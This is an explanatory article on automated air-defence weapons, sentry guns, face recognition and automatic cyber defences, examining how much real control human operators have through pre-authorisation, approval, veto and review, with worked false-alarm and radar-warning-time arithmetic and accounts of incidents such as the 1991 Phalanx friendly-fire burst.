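# Cybersecurity, surveillance and military AI systems that already run continuously, and how people oversee them

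## What continuous operation, adaptation and oversight mean

Armed forces, police and companies run automated systems that monitor a stretch of sky, a street or a computer network around the clock and respond to what they detect. Some of these systems only raise an alert. Others block a connection, cut a computer off from its network or fire a gun before anyone has reviewed the case. People oversee all of these systems, if only by choosing the settings and switching them on, but how much control this gives them varies widely between systems.

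On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi shore battery fired an anti-ship missile while American and British warships were shelling an Iraqi-occupied island. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. During the engagement, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar, and a Phalanx gun aboard USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, fired a burst at the chaff. The Phalanx is a radar-guided weapon that ships carry as a last defence against missiles, and this one was in automatic mode. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes the burst to a malfunction but gives no cause for it.

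Computer security has an equivalent called autonomous response, in which software itself blocks, isolates or disables something on a network. In a hypothetical but typical case, a laptop on an office network starts encrypting shared files at three in the morning, faster than any employee could. Security software cuts the laptop's connections within seconds. In the morning, an analyst finds out whether the software stopped an attack or interrupted a backup.

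In a typical police case, officers park a van with cameras outside a railway station, and software compares each passing face with a watchlist, the set of face images the police have loaded for the day. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

These cases differ in when a human decides, what can change while the system runs, who can stop it, and who checks afterwards. Aboard the Jarrett, the human decision was to choose automatic mode. The company decided weeks or months in advance, when it configured the software, while at the station an officer decides every time.

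### Running all day and acting alone

A system is in continuous operation when it senses and acts for hours or longer without a person starting each action. The actions may be small. Facial recognition software in a police van, for example, compares thousands of faces without being prompted, but an officer has to make the stop, which is the step that matters to a passer-by.

Autonomy is a different property from continuous operation. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, define it as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. One common use of the word, they write, describes the machine's relationship to a human controller, not its intelligence. Their example of an air-to-air missile shows autonomy without continuous operation. The pilot cannot recall the missile after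 launch, but it flies only once, at aircraft the pilot has chosen. They also think it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A landmine and a toaster both use a simple mechanical switch and act without further human approval once armed or loaded, but they differ in what the switch sets off.

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a system's individual actions. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes. With a *human out of the loop*, no person can approve or stop the action in time.

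The phrases apply to actions, so all three can apply to one system at once. Suppose a company sets its security software to drop suspicious data packets within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to object. The software isolates a laptop after a thirty-second countdown on an analyst's screen, which the analyst can cancel. It erases a machine only when the analyst clicks a button. Oversight can also vary within a single weapon. In a fact file archived in 2004, the US Navy describes a Phalanx that engages missiles and aircraft automatically but has a "man-in-the-loop system" for small fast boats, helicopters and similar threats.

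The position can also change from one hour to the next. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that switch back and forth between modes as the mission, the surroundings or the legal limits require. It found that air defences have two modes, one in which the operator must approve every launch and one in which the system fires by itself within set parameters unless the operator aborts.

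The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is open to question. Scharre and Horowitz count supervised missile defences as on the loop, but concede that the controllers may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can halt the system before it makes more. If the test is whether anyone could have stopped a particular shot, the human was out of the loop for the first wrong shot and could only stop later ones. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Rapier, then Britain's main air defence missile system, takes six seconds from detection to launch. A person can press a button in that time, but it is much less clear that they can work out that it needs pressing.

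### Four points at which people exercise oversight

People can oversee a system at four points. They can set in advance the conditions under which it may act (*pre-authorisation*), approve each action before it happens (*approval*), stop an action under way (*veto*), or examine it afterwards (*review*). Approval corresponds to a human in the loop, and veto to a human on the loop. Most public argument concerns these two, but in systems that act fast, most oversight happens through pre-authorisation and review.

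Pre-authorising a loitering weapon, which circles over an area until a target appears, settles only some of the decisions about an attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that people fix the flight time, the area and the category of target, and the weapon finds the target. Whoever launches the Israeli Harpy, an example in Scharre and Horowitz, knows that it will attack an enemy radar but not which one. A radar beside a hospital may meet the criteria as well as one in the desert. If the person who set the boundaries did not think of the hospital, nobody will consider it at a later step in the process.

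Requiring a person's approval is often a stronger form of oversight, but it is only as good as the information that person has. In air combat beyond visual range, Scharre and Horowitz write, the pilot has no picture of the target. A computer identifies it, usually from radar data. The pilot weighs this against the aircraft's height and speed, the signals that tell friend from foe and the general situation, then decides. The pilot is firmly in the loop, but much of what the pilot knows came through the machine. Target nomination systems, which propose people or places for attack and leave the approval to a person, all have the same problem. The officer at the railway station is better placed to judge, because the officer can look at the person's face.

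A veto works only if somebody is watching, recognises the error and has time to act. Even a working cancel button is useless if nobody is at the desk, as may happen at night. Scharre and Horowitz point out that defensive weapons have a practical advantage because the crew sits next to the machine and can override it through the hardware if the software fails or is hacked.

After a review, an analyst can reconnect a laptop that the system blocked, but nobody can undo a shot. Review can also improve the next round of pre-authorisation if the reviewers ask why the system acted as it did. The US Department of Defense account of the Jarrett comes from an inquiry into troops' exposure to depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing ammunition, so its investigators focused on where the rounds went. They recorded that the Navy never recovered the round that pierced the bulkhead, but they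 did not explain the gun's behaviour beyond writing "for some reason".

### Four senses of "adapting in real time"

People who sell or describe these systems often call them adaptive. The word can mean at least four things, each with different consequences for people trying to keep control of the systems.

In *reaction*, a system's behaviour changes with its input while its rules and model stay fixed. Phalanx, for example, corrects its aim as it fires without any change to its program. It does this by tracking both the incoming target and the stream of its own projectiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

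*Baseline updating* means that the system keeps revising its statistical model of what is normal and acts on departures from it. Security software might learn that a laptop sends about 200 megabytes a day to a handful of servers, and isolate it on the night it sends 40 gigabytes to an unknown address. If the owner takes up video editing and sends a little more each week, the software raises its estimate of normal traffic. It may do so just as readily when an intruder increases the traffic in small steps.

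In *retraining*, developers change the model or its detection rules and release a new version to systems in use. For example, a facial recognition supplier trains its model on more photographs, tests the result and ships it, and a police force installs it. Between releases, the model compares faces in the same way, however many it has processed.

In *online learning*, a model changes its own parameters during operation, without a release step. An e-mail filter does this if it adjusts its internal weights each time the user marks a message as junk. Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that a deployed weapon might learn something its makers never intended unless they freeze the learning algorithm at the end of training. In 2017 they also considered machine learning in weapons to be experimental, a judgement that is now more dated than their warning. A system can use a learned model without learning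 online, as when a drone recognises vehicles with a trained model whose parameters stay fixed after launch.

There is no sharp line between baseline updating and online learning, since a baseline is also a set of numbers that the software rewrites. One way to compare the kinds of adaptation is by when a system needs to be tested again. If a system only reacts, a test stays valid as long as the program and the conditions stay the same. If it is retrained, each test applies only to the version tested. Two companies running the same version of a baseline-updating product can see it behave differently because each has its own baseline, so a trial at one is weak evidence about the other. With online learning, the model may have changed within a week of passing its test.

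People apply the label "AI" both to decades-old automation built on fixed rules and to models that have learned from data, so the label alone does not identify the kind of system. Scharre and Horowitz describe the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a landmine as following a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight lies between two values. The news outlet Anews points out that an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it, does not have to rely on AI.

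A learned model is harder to oversee than a rule-based system because it has no written rules that an engineer can read. It can also fail in ways that no person would. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite research in which a change to a photograph, too slight for the human eye to see, could make software label a lion as a library.

### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

Most of what a continuously operating system examines is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. In an invented example, security software examines 10 million events a day on a large network. Ten are real attacks, and the software catches all ten. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that it wrongly treats as attacks, is 0.01%, so it also raises about 1,000 false alarms a day.

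| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless events | about 1,000 | about 9,998,990 | 9,999,990 |
| All events | about 1,010 | about 9,998,990 | 10,000,000 |

The software wrongly blocks about 1,000 events a day and correctly blocks 10. It judges 99.99% of all events correctly, but 99% of its blocks are mistakes. A brochure that printed only the 99.99% figure would be accurate but misleading.

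In general, with *a* attacks, *h* harmless events, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of blocks that are right is

*ad* / (*ad* + *hf*).

In the example, this is 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. Better detection can't raise it, since *d* is already 100%. To make even half the blocks correct, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to one in a million.

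The result affects where in the process to put a person. At 1,010 blocks a day, the software makes one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs five minutes to judge each, approving every block takes 84 hours of work a day, more than ten full shifts. An analyst who has just dismissed ninety-nine alarms also may not look hard at the hundredth. A company may reasonably prefer to let the software act and repair the errors later, so long as the errors do little harm. Wrongly dropping a packet usually does none, because the sending computer tries again, but the effects of wrongly isolating a computer on a hospital ward could be serious.

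The same arithmetic applies to face recognition, since few of the people who walk past a police camera are on the watchlist. A false alert is an alert on a person, event or object that is not what the system identified it as. In face recognition, it can lead officers to stop the wrong person. In real operations, unlike in the example, nobody can fill in the top row of the table with confidence, because an attack that the software misses leaves no alert to count.

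### What the evidence can show

Militaries keep much of this field secret, and much of the public information comes from sellers. In January 2024 CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer USS Gravely had shot down an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The announcement gave the hour but did not name the weapon the ship had used. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), an anonymous official confirmed that it was the ship's Phalanx, but declined to comment on why the crew had not relied on a weapon with a longer range. Boulanin and Verbruggen looked for at least three independent sources on each of the 381 military systems in their dataset, but often could not verify what they found, and added a colour code for reliability.

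Each kind of source on these systems leaves gaps. Technical documents list a weapon's modes but rarely show which one a crew had selected on a given night. Companies that operate cyber defences can count what their software blocked, not what it missed, and many of them also sell it. Police statistics cover alerts, stops and arrests in real streets, where nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Independent testers know who is on the watchlist, but their test conditions may not match the street. Leaks and court records expose surveillance that its owners never meant to describe, usually in fragments and often years late. Soldiers and officials who talk about target nomination systems can say how long an approval took, though they may have reasons to accuse or excuse, and outsiders can seldom check their accounts. Wreckage and video may prove that a drone hit a vehicle, but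 they are poor evidence of whether a pilot guided it all the way or left the last part of the flight to terminal guidance, the onboard steering software. Accident investigators can obtain logs and interview crews as few others can, but they study failures, so their findings don't show how often systems fail. Experimenters can measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should have led a person to reject it, but only in participants who know that nobody will die. Laws and directives set out who must decide and what checks must come first. They don't show whether anyone complies, and for military systems that information is often classified.

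## Technical documents on weapons that fire automatically in defence

Weapons that protect a ship, base or tank from incoming fire are among the oldest automatic weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented during the Second World War. They write that radars and computers have improved since then, but the principle is the same. A radar finds the target, and a computer ranks it against other targets, aims the weapon and, in some modes, fires it. Manuals, fact sheets and sales brochures describe these systems in some detail.

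### What two surveys counted

Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset, which runs to April 2017, covers 381 military systems, of which 175 carry weapons. In 154 systems, a few of them unarmed, software does at least part of the targeting. In 50 of these it advises a person who decides whether to attack, and in 49 it can attack without an operator's direct involvement. For another 31 of the 154, mostly air defences, the two researchers could not tell after a year's work on public sources whether the software only advises or also fires.

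The researchers drew on industry guides, company websites, news reports, scientific articles, interviews and YouTube videos, and concentrated on twelve large arms-producing countries. They left out guided missiles and torpedoes, which would have needed a separate study, and do not claim to have found everything. They found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type.

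*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) describes 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states had operated. Watts and Bode compiled it from manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' fact sheets, think-tank reports, the press and other databases. Each entry lists the system's range, targets, upgrades, automated functions and response time, with "No Data Available" where they found nothing. They warn that many capabilities are secret, that published descriptions of autonomy are vague and sometimes contradictory, and that they do not know the rules of engagement crews follow.

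The two surveys share some sources, so when they agree on a detail, both may have taken it from the same source. Watts and Bode take their six-second response time for the British Rapier missile from Boulanin and Verbruggen, who took it from a military news website. Both surveys also rely heavily on the same article on NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons, to describe the workings of Phalanx, the ship's gun that hit USS Missouri in 1991.

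Both counts are also dated. Watts and Bode listed Britain's Sky Sabre missile system as due to enter service in the early 2020s, and noted that the US Army had received its first battery of Iron Dome, an Israeli rocket defence, in late 2020. In April 2024, a report listed on The War Zone's *20mm Mk15 Phalanx CIWS* page described a US Navy plan to put Rolling Airframe Missiles, a type of short-range interceptor, on most of its Arleigh Burke destroyers. The plan does not show how many ships now carry them.

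### How Phalanx chooses a target and fires

A Phalanx has two radars on the same mount as its gun, one to search and one to track. In the sequence that Watts and Bode reproduce, the search radar picks up an approaching object about ten miles away. The software starts a track, which is a running estimate of where the object is and where it is going, and gives it a priority.

Boulanin and Verbruggen list three tests that the software then applies. The object must be getting closer, its predicted path must lead to the ship, and its speed must be between a minimum and a maximum that the crew can adjust by hand. None of the tests identifies the object. Larger air defences often carry equipment that sends an aircraft a coded challenge and waits for the right reply, but this is uncommon on close-in guns. Even where a ship has it, the equipment can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly, because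 one that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter.

By these tests, the gun aboard USS Jarrett should not have fired at the Missouri's chaff in 1991, because chaff drifts at roughly the speed of the wind. This fits the official view that the gun malfunctioned, unless the crew had set the minimum target speed very low.

The tracking radar locks on to the missile at about five miles. The gun opens fire at about two miles, or at whatever range the software calculates to be best. Early versions fired 3,000 rounds a minute. The computer uses the radar's tracks of the missile and the rounds to measure the gap between them, then moves the barrels to close it. FAS calls this closed-loop fire control. An ordinary gunner makes the same kind of correction, more slowly, when he sees his tracer bullets pass to the left of the target.

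The gun keeps firing until the software determines that the threat is over. It then turns to the next target or stops, while the search radar keeps running. According to Watts and Bode, Phalanx can process up to six threats at once. The system also automatically makes the first assessment of whether it has destroyed a target.

The U.S. Navy's current fact file calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon that performs all these functions autonomously. Other entries in Watts and Bode's catalogue seem to contradict this. Thales advertises that its Dutch Goalkeeper gun automatically performs the entire process from surveillance to destruction, and one of Watts and Bode's sources describes the Russian AK-630M as "completely automatic". Either the Navy means something narrower than its wording suggests, or at least one of these descriptions is exaggerated.

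A naval training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the program goes from search to kill without further approval, but an operator can break off an engagement with a manual override, so a person is on the loop. In manual mode, the program searches, evaluates and displays "recommend fire", and the operator, who is in the loop, fires the gun. The crew can work the weapon from a panel near the gun or from another in the combat information centre, where they follow the battle on screens.

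Manual mode did not prevent an accident in 1996, when the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a practice target. The aircraft's crew survived. The ship's Phalanx gun had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. Watts and Bode quote a review board's finding that the gun was in manual control and that the gunnery officer ordered it to fire before the aircraft had left the engagement zone.

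### The time available to a ship's crew

The usual argument for automatic mode is that a crew has too little time. Some simple geometry shows how little. A missile that skims the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close. From a height *h*, the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers usually do the sum with a radius one third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distances in kilometres, the horizon is then 4.12√*h* away. Radar and missile come into each other's view when their two horizons meet, so the distances add up:

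*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 850 metres per second covers it in 32 seconds.

The table combines this with the published Phalanx sequence, taking the miles in it as land miles and the missile's speed as constant.

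| Event | Distance from ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the radar horizon | 28 km | 92 s | 32 s |
| Phalanx search radar picks it up | 16 km | 54 s | 19 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 8 km | 27 s | 9 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3 km | 11 s | 4 s |

If the recommendation to fire appears when the tracking radar locks on, an operator in manual mode has about 16 seconds to respond to the slower missile before the gun's best moment to fire, and about 6 seconds to respond to the faster one. These figures are generous because they assume that the radar detects the missile at once and that nobody is looking at another screen. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* puts the time from first detecting an anti-ship missile to engaging it at less than a minute.

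NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, says close-in weapons are designed to respond automatically, faster than people can react. As with the Rapier, though, the main difficulty is judgement, because six seconds is hardly enough time to find out whether a dot on the screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft whose radio has failed. If six fast missiles come over the horizon together, the crew has about five seconds for each.

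Raising the radar adds limited warning time because the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of the radar's height. Doubling the height to 40 metres moves the horizon out to about 35 km, which adds 25 seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one. An aircraft with its own radar can detect missiles much further away and warn the ship, which may give the ship minutes to respond instead of seconds.

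Human judgement in such an engagement therefore has to come earlier, as pre-authorisation. Before the missile appears, the crew can consider which speeds count as threatening, whether friendly aircraft are nearby, and whether the danger justifies automatic mode. Once it appears, the gun applies their decisions. This argument is strong for a last-ditch gun but weaker for longer-range weapons, whose crews often have time to approve a launch. It also depends on the speed of missiles. Small boats are slow enough for a person to look first, and Watts and Bode report that early versions of the current Phalanx model needed a person to point the gun at them.

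### Aegis and Patriot

Aegis links the radar, computers and weapons of American and allied warships into one combat system. Its radar can reportedly track more than a hundred targets, far more than a crew could follow unaided. Because Aegis can attack as well as defend, it matters when crews let it fire by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, but the public evidence for this is thin. They cite a 2005 conference paper about computer simulations of naval air defence, and Watts and Bode cite Boulanin and Verbruggen for the claim.

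Patriot is a land-based missile system that armies use against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar and launchers are unmanned. According to Watts and Bode, three people work in the engagement control station, the only crewed part. In the late 1980s a software upgrade let Patriot intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which required more automation. John Hawley, who helped develop the system and later studied it, considers such engagements "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation".

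Descriptions of the Patriot crew's role differ. In the catalogue, one think tank calls the system "nearly autonomous" but says that a person must take the final decision to launch. The BBC reports that it can run automatically, with an operator able to override it. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, wrote in 2005 of "man-in-the-loop (human) override", which confuses a person in the loop with one on the loop. Patriot, like other air defences, has both modes, so each account probably describes a real setting but would mislead a reader who saw only that one.

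In either mode, crews exert much of their influence through what they enter beforehand. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that crews generally keep air defences updated with the flight paths of airliners and friendly military aircraft. The system uses these to define zones where it can attack safely. It also ranks targets by criteria people set in advance, such as how soon each will hit. The zones stay safe as long as aircraft follow their planned paths. Crews using Aegis and Patriot have nonetheless shot down an airliner and allied jets, in accidents that investigators later examined.

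### Iron Dome, tank defences and sentry guns

Israel's Iron Dome protects towns and bases against rockets and shells. A radar tracks the rocket, and software predicts where it will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the software advises against firing an interceptor. The system has automatic and manual modes. In 2020 the US Department of Defense described it as always having a person in the loop, while other analysts cited in Watts and Bode's catalogue call it "fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets".

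In March 2018, someone in Gaza fired a heavy machine gun, and Iron Dome launched three salvos of interceptors at the bullets. General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, blamed "system over-sensitivity" and denied any human or technical error. He explained that the system had reported something that behaved like a ballistic missile heading for an Israeli community, and "we had five seconds to decide". He added that his forces treat anything launched from the ground towards Israeli territory as a threat. In five seconds, the crew approving the launch could do little more than apply an existing rule to a classification they couldn't check. The alert was false even though a person was in charge of the response, and the only loss was interceptors. Haimovich said that his forces would learn from the incident, which is one of the few references to review in either survey.

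Active protection systems defend tanks against incoming weapons, much as Phalanx defends ships. A sensor detects an incoming rocket, a computer checks its speed and path, and a launcher on the vehicle fires a small rocket or a blast of pellets at it. Examples are Russia's Arena, which fits the T-80 tank, and Israel's Trophy. Boulanin and Verbruggen found 17 models that physically strike the incoming weapon, seven of which were in use by 2017. Once switched on, all 17 can carry out this sequence without human input.

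Trophy, which protects vehicles from anti-tank missiles, has too little time to wait for a person to approve each shot. According to a US congressional report, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. The crew can switch Trophy off, but nobody can approve or cancel a particular shot, so the human is out of the loop for that action. When Trophy is on an unmanned vehicle, published details suggest that it shuts down if the radio link to the operator fails.

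The main danger is to people near the tank. Many of these systems use explosive rounds, and the US military hesitated over them partly because they could hurt civilians or its own infantry. Israel's use of Trophy in Gaza in 2014 reportedly caused no civilian casualties. But Boulanin and Verbruggen stress that such systems had seen little combat and that not much was known about the doctrine for their use, so one campaign is only weak evidence that they are safe for people nearby.

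Sentry guns differ from all of these because they aim at people. Boulanin and Verbruggen found three models: the South Korean SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech. The guns use cameras and heat sensors to detect human figures. The Super aEgis II's maker says it can do this at up to 3 km by day. The guns cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, though the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender.

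Accounts differ on whether any of these guns has ever fired, or even stood guard, in automatic mode. The reports that Boulanin and Verbruggen follow describe no automatic firing by the SGR-A1 or Sentry Tech. In these reports, the gun alerts an operator, who can warn the intruder through a loudspeaker and then decides whether to shoot. The SGR-A1 reportedly needed at least two people for each gun, an operator and a commander.

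DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II gun to do everything by itself, including challenging intruders aloud. Prospective customers worried about mistakes, so the company added safeguards. The gun now has a mode in which an operator must enter a password before it can fire, a mode in which it fires unless a supervisor overrides it, and a mode without live supervision. DODAAM reported in 2015 that all its customers used the password mode. They included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the gun guarded air bases. The report may well be true, but DODAAM has an obvious interest in saying so, and a customer could change the setting without telling anyone.

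It is not even clear where these guns have been deployed. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that South Korea never placed them in the demilitarised zone (DMZ) on its northern border, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. But a newspaper article they cite is headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ".

### Who switches on automatic mode, and who can stop it

Boulanin and Verbruggen state that a commander decides whether to activate an air defence system, supervises it while it runs and can stop it at any time. They assume that close-in guns normally run with a human on the loop, because these guns are the last line of defence, but they found too little information to compare rules of engagement between systems. They write that the choice of mode for missile defences such as Patriot and Iron Dome depends on the threat and the circumstances. In practice, this probably means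 that the mode changes with the alert level.

The public texts also describe several ways to stop these weapons from firing. An operator can override a Phalanx, a tank crew can turn off its protection system, and the Super aEgis II can be kept locked with a password. Engagement zones restrict where an air defence may shoot. Locks and zones take effect before the first round is fired, but an override usually comes after it. If a sailor takes two seconds to notice a mistake and stop a gun that fires 3,000 rounds a minute, the gun will already have fired 100 rounds.

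The Phalanx training text gives the location of the control panels, but not who may order automatic mode, how many people must be on watch or for how long. Such rules would normally be in a ship's own standing orders, which navies have good reason to keep secret because an enemy could use them to work out when the gun is off.

The surveys and manuals don't show which mode crews use in combat. According to them, the Phalanx aboard USS Gravely, which shot down a Houthi missile in January 2024, could have been in automatic or manual mode. Only the ship's logs or an account from the crew would show which. Automatic mode is the likelier guess for a fast missile at close range, because the crew has little time to respond. But the Yugiri's gun was in manual mode, which nobody could have learned from a description of the weapon.

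### What changes while these weapons run

Most of the adaptation in these weapons is reaction, such as Phalanx adjusting its aim. Iron Dome also reacts, using fixed rules to recalculate where a rocket will land during its flight. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that target recognition software compares what the sensors detect with stored signatures and cannot learn new ones once deployed. A crew can change how the system behaves by entering new flight paths or speed limits, but this is not baseline updating because people are changing the settings.

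Larger changes come with new versions, which are the equivalent of retraining even where engineers rewrite rules and no model learns from data. Phalanx has had several such upgrades. Watts and Bode report that the US Navy used to develop a new version of Aegis every five or six years and install it only on new ships and those in mid-life refit. The Navy now aims to develop one every four years for all ships that use the system. A crew may therefore use software that behaves differently from the version it trained on, but the change happens on a known date and testers can examine the new version first.

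The label "artificial intelligence" doesn't show whether a system runs a fixed program either. In 2020 the US Department of Defense applied it to Iron Dome's prediction of where a rocket will fall, which Boulanin and Verbruggen had described in 2017 as threat assessment by predefined criteria. Also in 2020, unnamed Russian military sources told the press that software for the Pantsir air defence system assesses the tactical situation and selects the best tactic, which a fixed program could also do. The account, which Watts and Bode repeat, does not indicate that Pantsir changes its own parameters in service.

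Jammers, transmitters that deceive or drown out an enemy's radar, are the most likely systems to use online learning. A conventional jammer reacts by comparing the signal it receives with a library of known radars and transmitting the stored response. If it meets an unfamiliar radar, engineers have to analyse the recording later and add an entry to the library. A jammer that learned in operation would try different signals, observe whether the radar lost track of the aircraft, and adjust its parameters accordingly.

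It is unclear whether any jammer in service does this. Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed weapons and military robots, and Watts and Bode surveyed air defences, so a jamming pod on a crewed aircraft falls outside both surveys. Boulanin and Verbruggen judged in 2017 that machine learning in weapons was still experimental, but such a jammer could have entered service since then. A manufacturer who calls a jammer "adaptive" may mean only that it picks quickly from its library. Good evidence would be a test report showing that the parameters stored in the jammer after a flight differed from those technicians had loaded before it.

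## Operators' data on cyber defences that block and isolate automatically

Automatic cyber defences produce far more operating data than automatic weapons do because they act far more often. Cloudflare, an American company that protects more than a fifth of the web, blocks an attack about every half second, while a ship's Phalanx gun may never fire in combat. Operators of cyber defences publish some of this data, and nearly all of them also sell the defences.

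### Filtering floods of traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, an attacker makes many computers send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real visitors. The attacker often uses a botnet, a network of devices that malicious software has taken over. In November 2025, a botnet called Aisuru/Kimwolf launched the largest DDoS attack Cloudflare had disclosed until then. The attack peaked at 31.4 terabits per second and lasted 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News (2026). About 314,000 home connections, each sending 100 megabits per second, would produce the same peak traffic.

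Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works* describes the filtering step by step. Software analyses samples of the traffic away from its main path, so visitors notice no delay. It compares the samples with rules that describe known attack tools, malformed requests and excessive volumes. When traffic matches a rule, the software creates a fingerprint from features that the attack requests share, such as the browser they name, the page they ask for and the version of encryption they use. If the traffic comes from thousands of addresses, the software leaves the sender's address out of the fingerprint, because it is a poor sign of who is attacking. The software then sends the fingerprint to Cloudflare's servers as a temporary rule. The servers refuse matching requests or make the sender pass a test first, and the rule expires shortly after matching traffic stops.

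Detection and blocking take up to three seconds on average. At that speed, the filter would have had 32 of the November flood's 35 seconds to block traffic. An analyst who needed five minutes to judge the alert would have finished more than four minutes after the flood ended. No person approves each block. This adaptation is classed as reaction because the software writes new blocking rules by a fixed procedure and then discards them.

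Floods as large as the one in November are rare. In the first half of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) stopped 935 attacks above one terabit per second out of 23.2 million attacks on the network layer, the part of the internet that moves packets between addresses. In the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks of that size among 18.2 million, down from 805 in the second quarter. Cloudflare suggests that police action against four large botnets may explain the drop.

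Most attacks are small and short. In the first half of the year, 90.6% ended in under ten minutes, and in the third quarter 96% did. Cloudflare concludes that there is "no practical window for human intervention", whether an attack lasts half a minute or ten minutes. The claim is convincing for half a minute but exaggerated for ten, since an analyst already at the desk can do a good deal in that time. Cloudflare also has a commercial reason to make it, because it sells always-on protection and says in the same passage that services customers switch on during an attack are too slow.

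Figures from other companies suggest that very short attacks are the exception. NETSCOUT, which also sells protection against floods, recorded more than 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026. Only 3.1% lasted a minute or less, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026). The network operator Arelion (2026) reports an average duration of 8.9 minutes. IT Masters Mag's *Ataques DDoS de +1 Tbps se multiplicaron por seis* (2026) reports that the share of attacks lasting more than three hours rose from 0.387% in the first quarter to 0.828% in the second. In Cloudflare's third-quarter data, the longest attack by one family of botnets lasted 49.7 hours.

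The number of attacks is a better argument for automation than their length. If 4% of the third quarter's 18.2 million attacks lasted ten minutes or more, Cloudflare faced about 7,900 of these longer attacks a day. No team could have dealt with all of them, even though a person would have had time to deal with any single one. Waiting for a person to respond is also risky because, according to Cloudflare, even a short burst can disrupt traffic routing and cause applications to fail, and repairs can take hours or days.

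A filter can also block real visitors who match the fingerprint. Customers who notice this can lower a rule's sensitivity, or set the rule to log matching traffic without blocking it until they find a level that works. Neither of Cloudflare's 2026 reports includes a count of visitors blocked by mistake.

Such mistakes are more likely when attackers spread a flood of traffic over a whole range of addresses, a method called carpet-bombing. These attacks made up 4.54% of those NETSCOUT observed. The traffic to each address can be too low to trigger detection while the total overwhelms the network. An operator who responds by blocking broadly can cut off customers across the range.

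### Containing devices and accounts

Flood filters mostly block outsiders, but software that contains an intruder inside a company's network has to act against the company's own computers and employees, so its mistakes affect people the company needs.

Microsoft's Defender security products include a feature called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from computers, accounts, e-mail and online applications into a single incident, identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls, and then contains or disables them.

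Training slides from Infinigate (2024), a distributor of security products, give an example of such a combination. An employee clicks a link in an e-mail, the employee's computer connects to an internet address through the port that ordinary websites use, and someone then signs in to a company account from that same address. None of these events alone would justify locking anyone out. Together they suggest that the employee typed a password into a fake sign-in page and that the page's operator is now using it, because employees don't normally sign in from the address of a website they have just visited.

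Microsoft says it keeps its confidence level for containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data. By confidence it means precision, the share of a detector's hits that are right, so if the figure is correct, at most 1% of containments are wrong. In the invented example at the start, 99% of the blocks were mistakes despite 99.99% accuracy, because attacks were so rare. Precision is a much stricter measure than accuracy because it already takes that rarity into account.

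The figure still comes from the company that sells the product. Microsoft itself classifies the hits as right or wrong, using machine learning, comparison across its products and expert review. It does not give the number of containments, so outsiders cannot work out how many are wrong each year. The figure also excludes attacks that the detectors miss. A seller can raise precision by having the software act only on the clearest cases, but more intruders then go uncontained.

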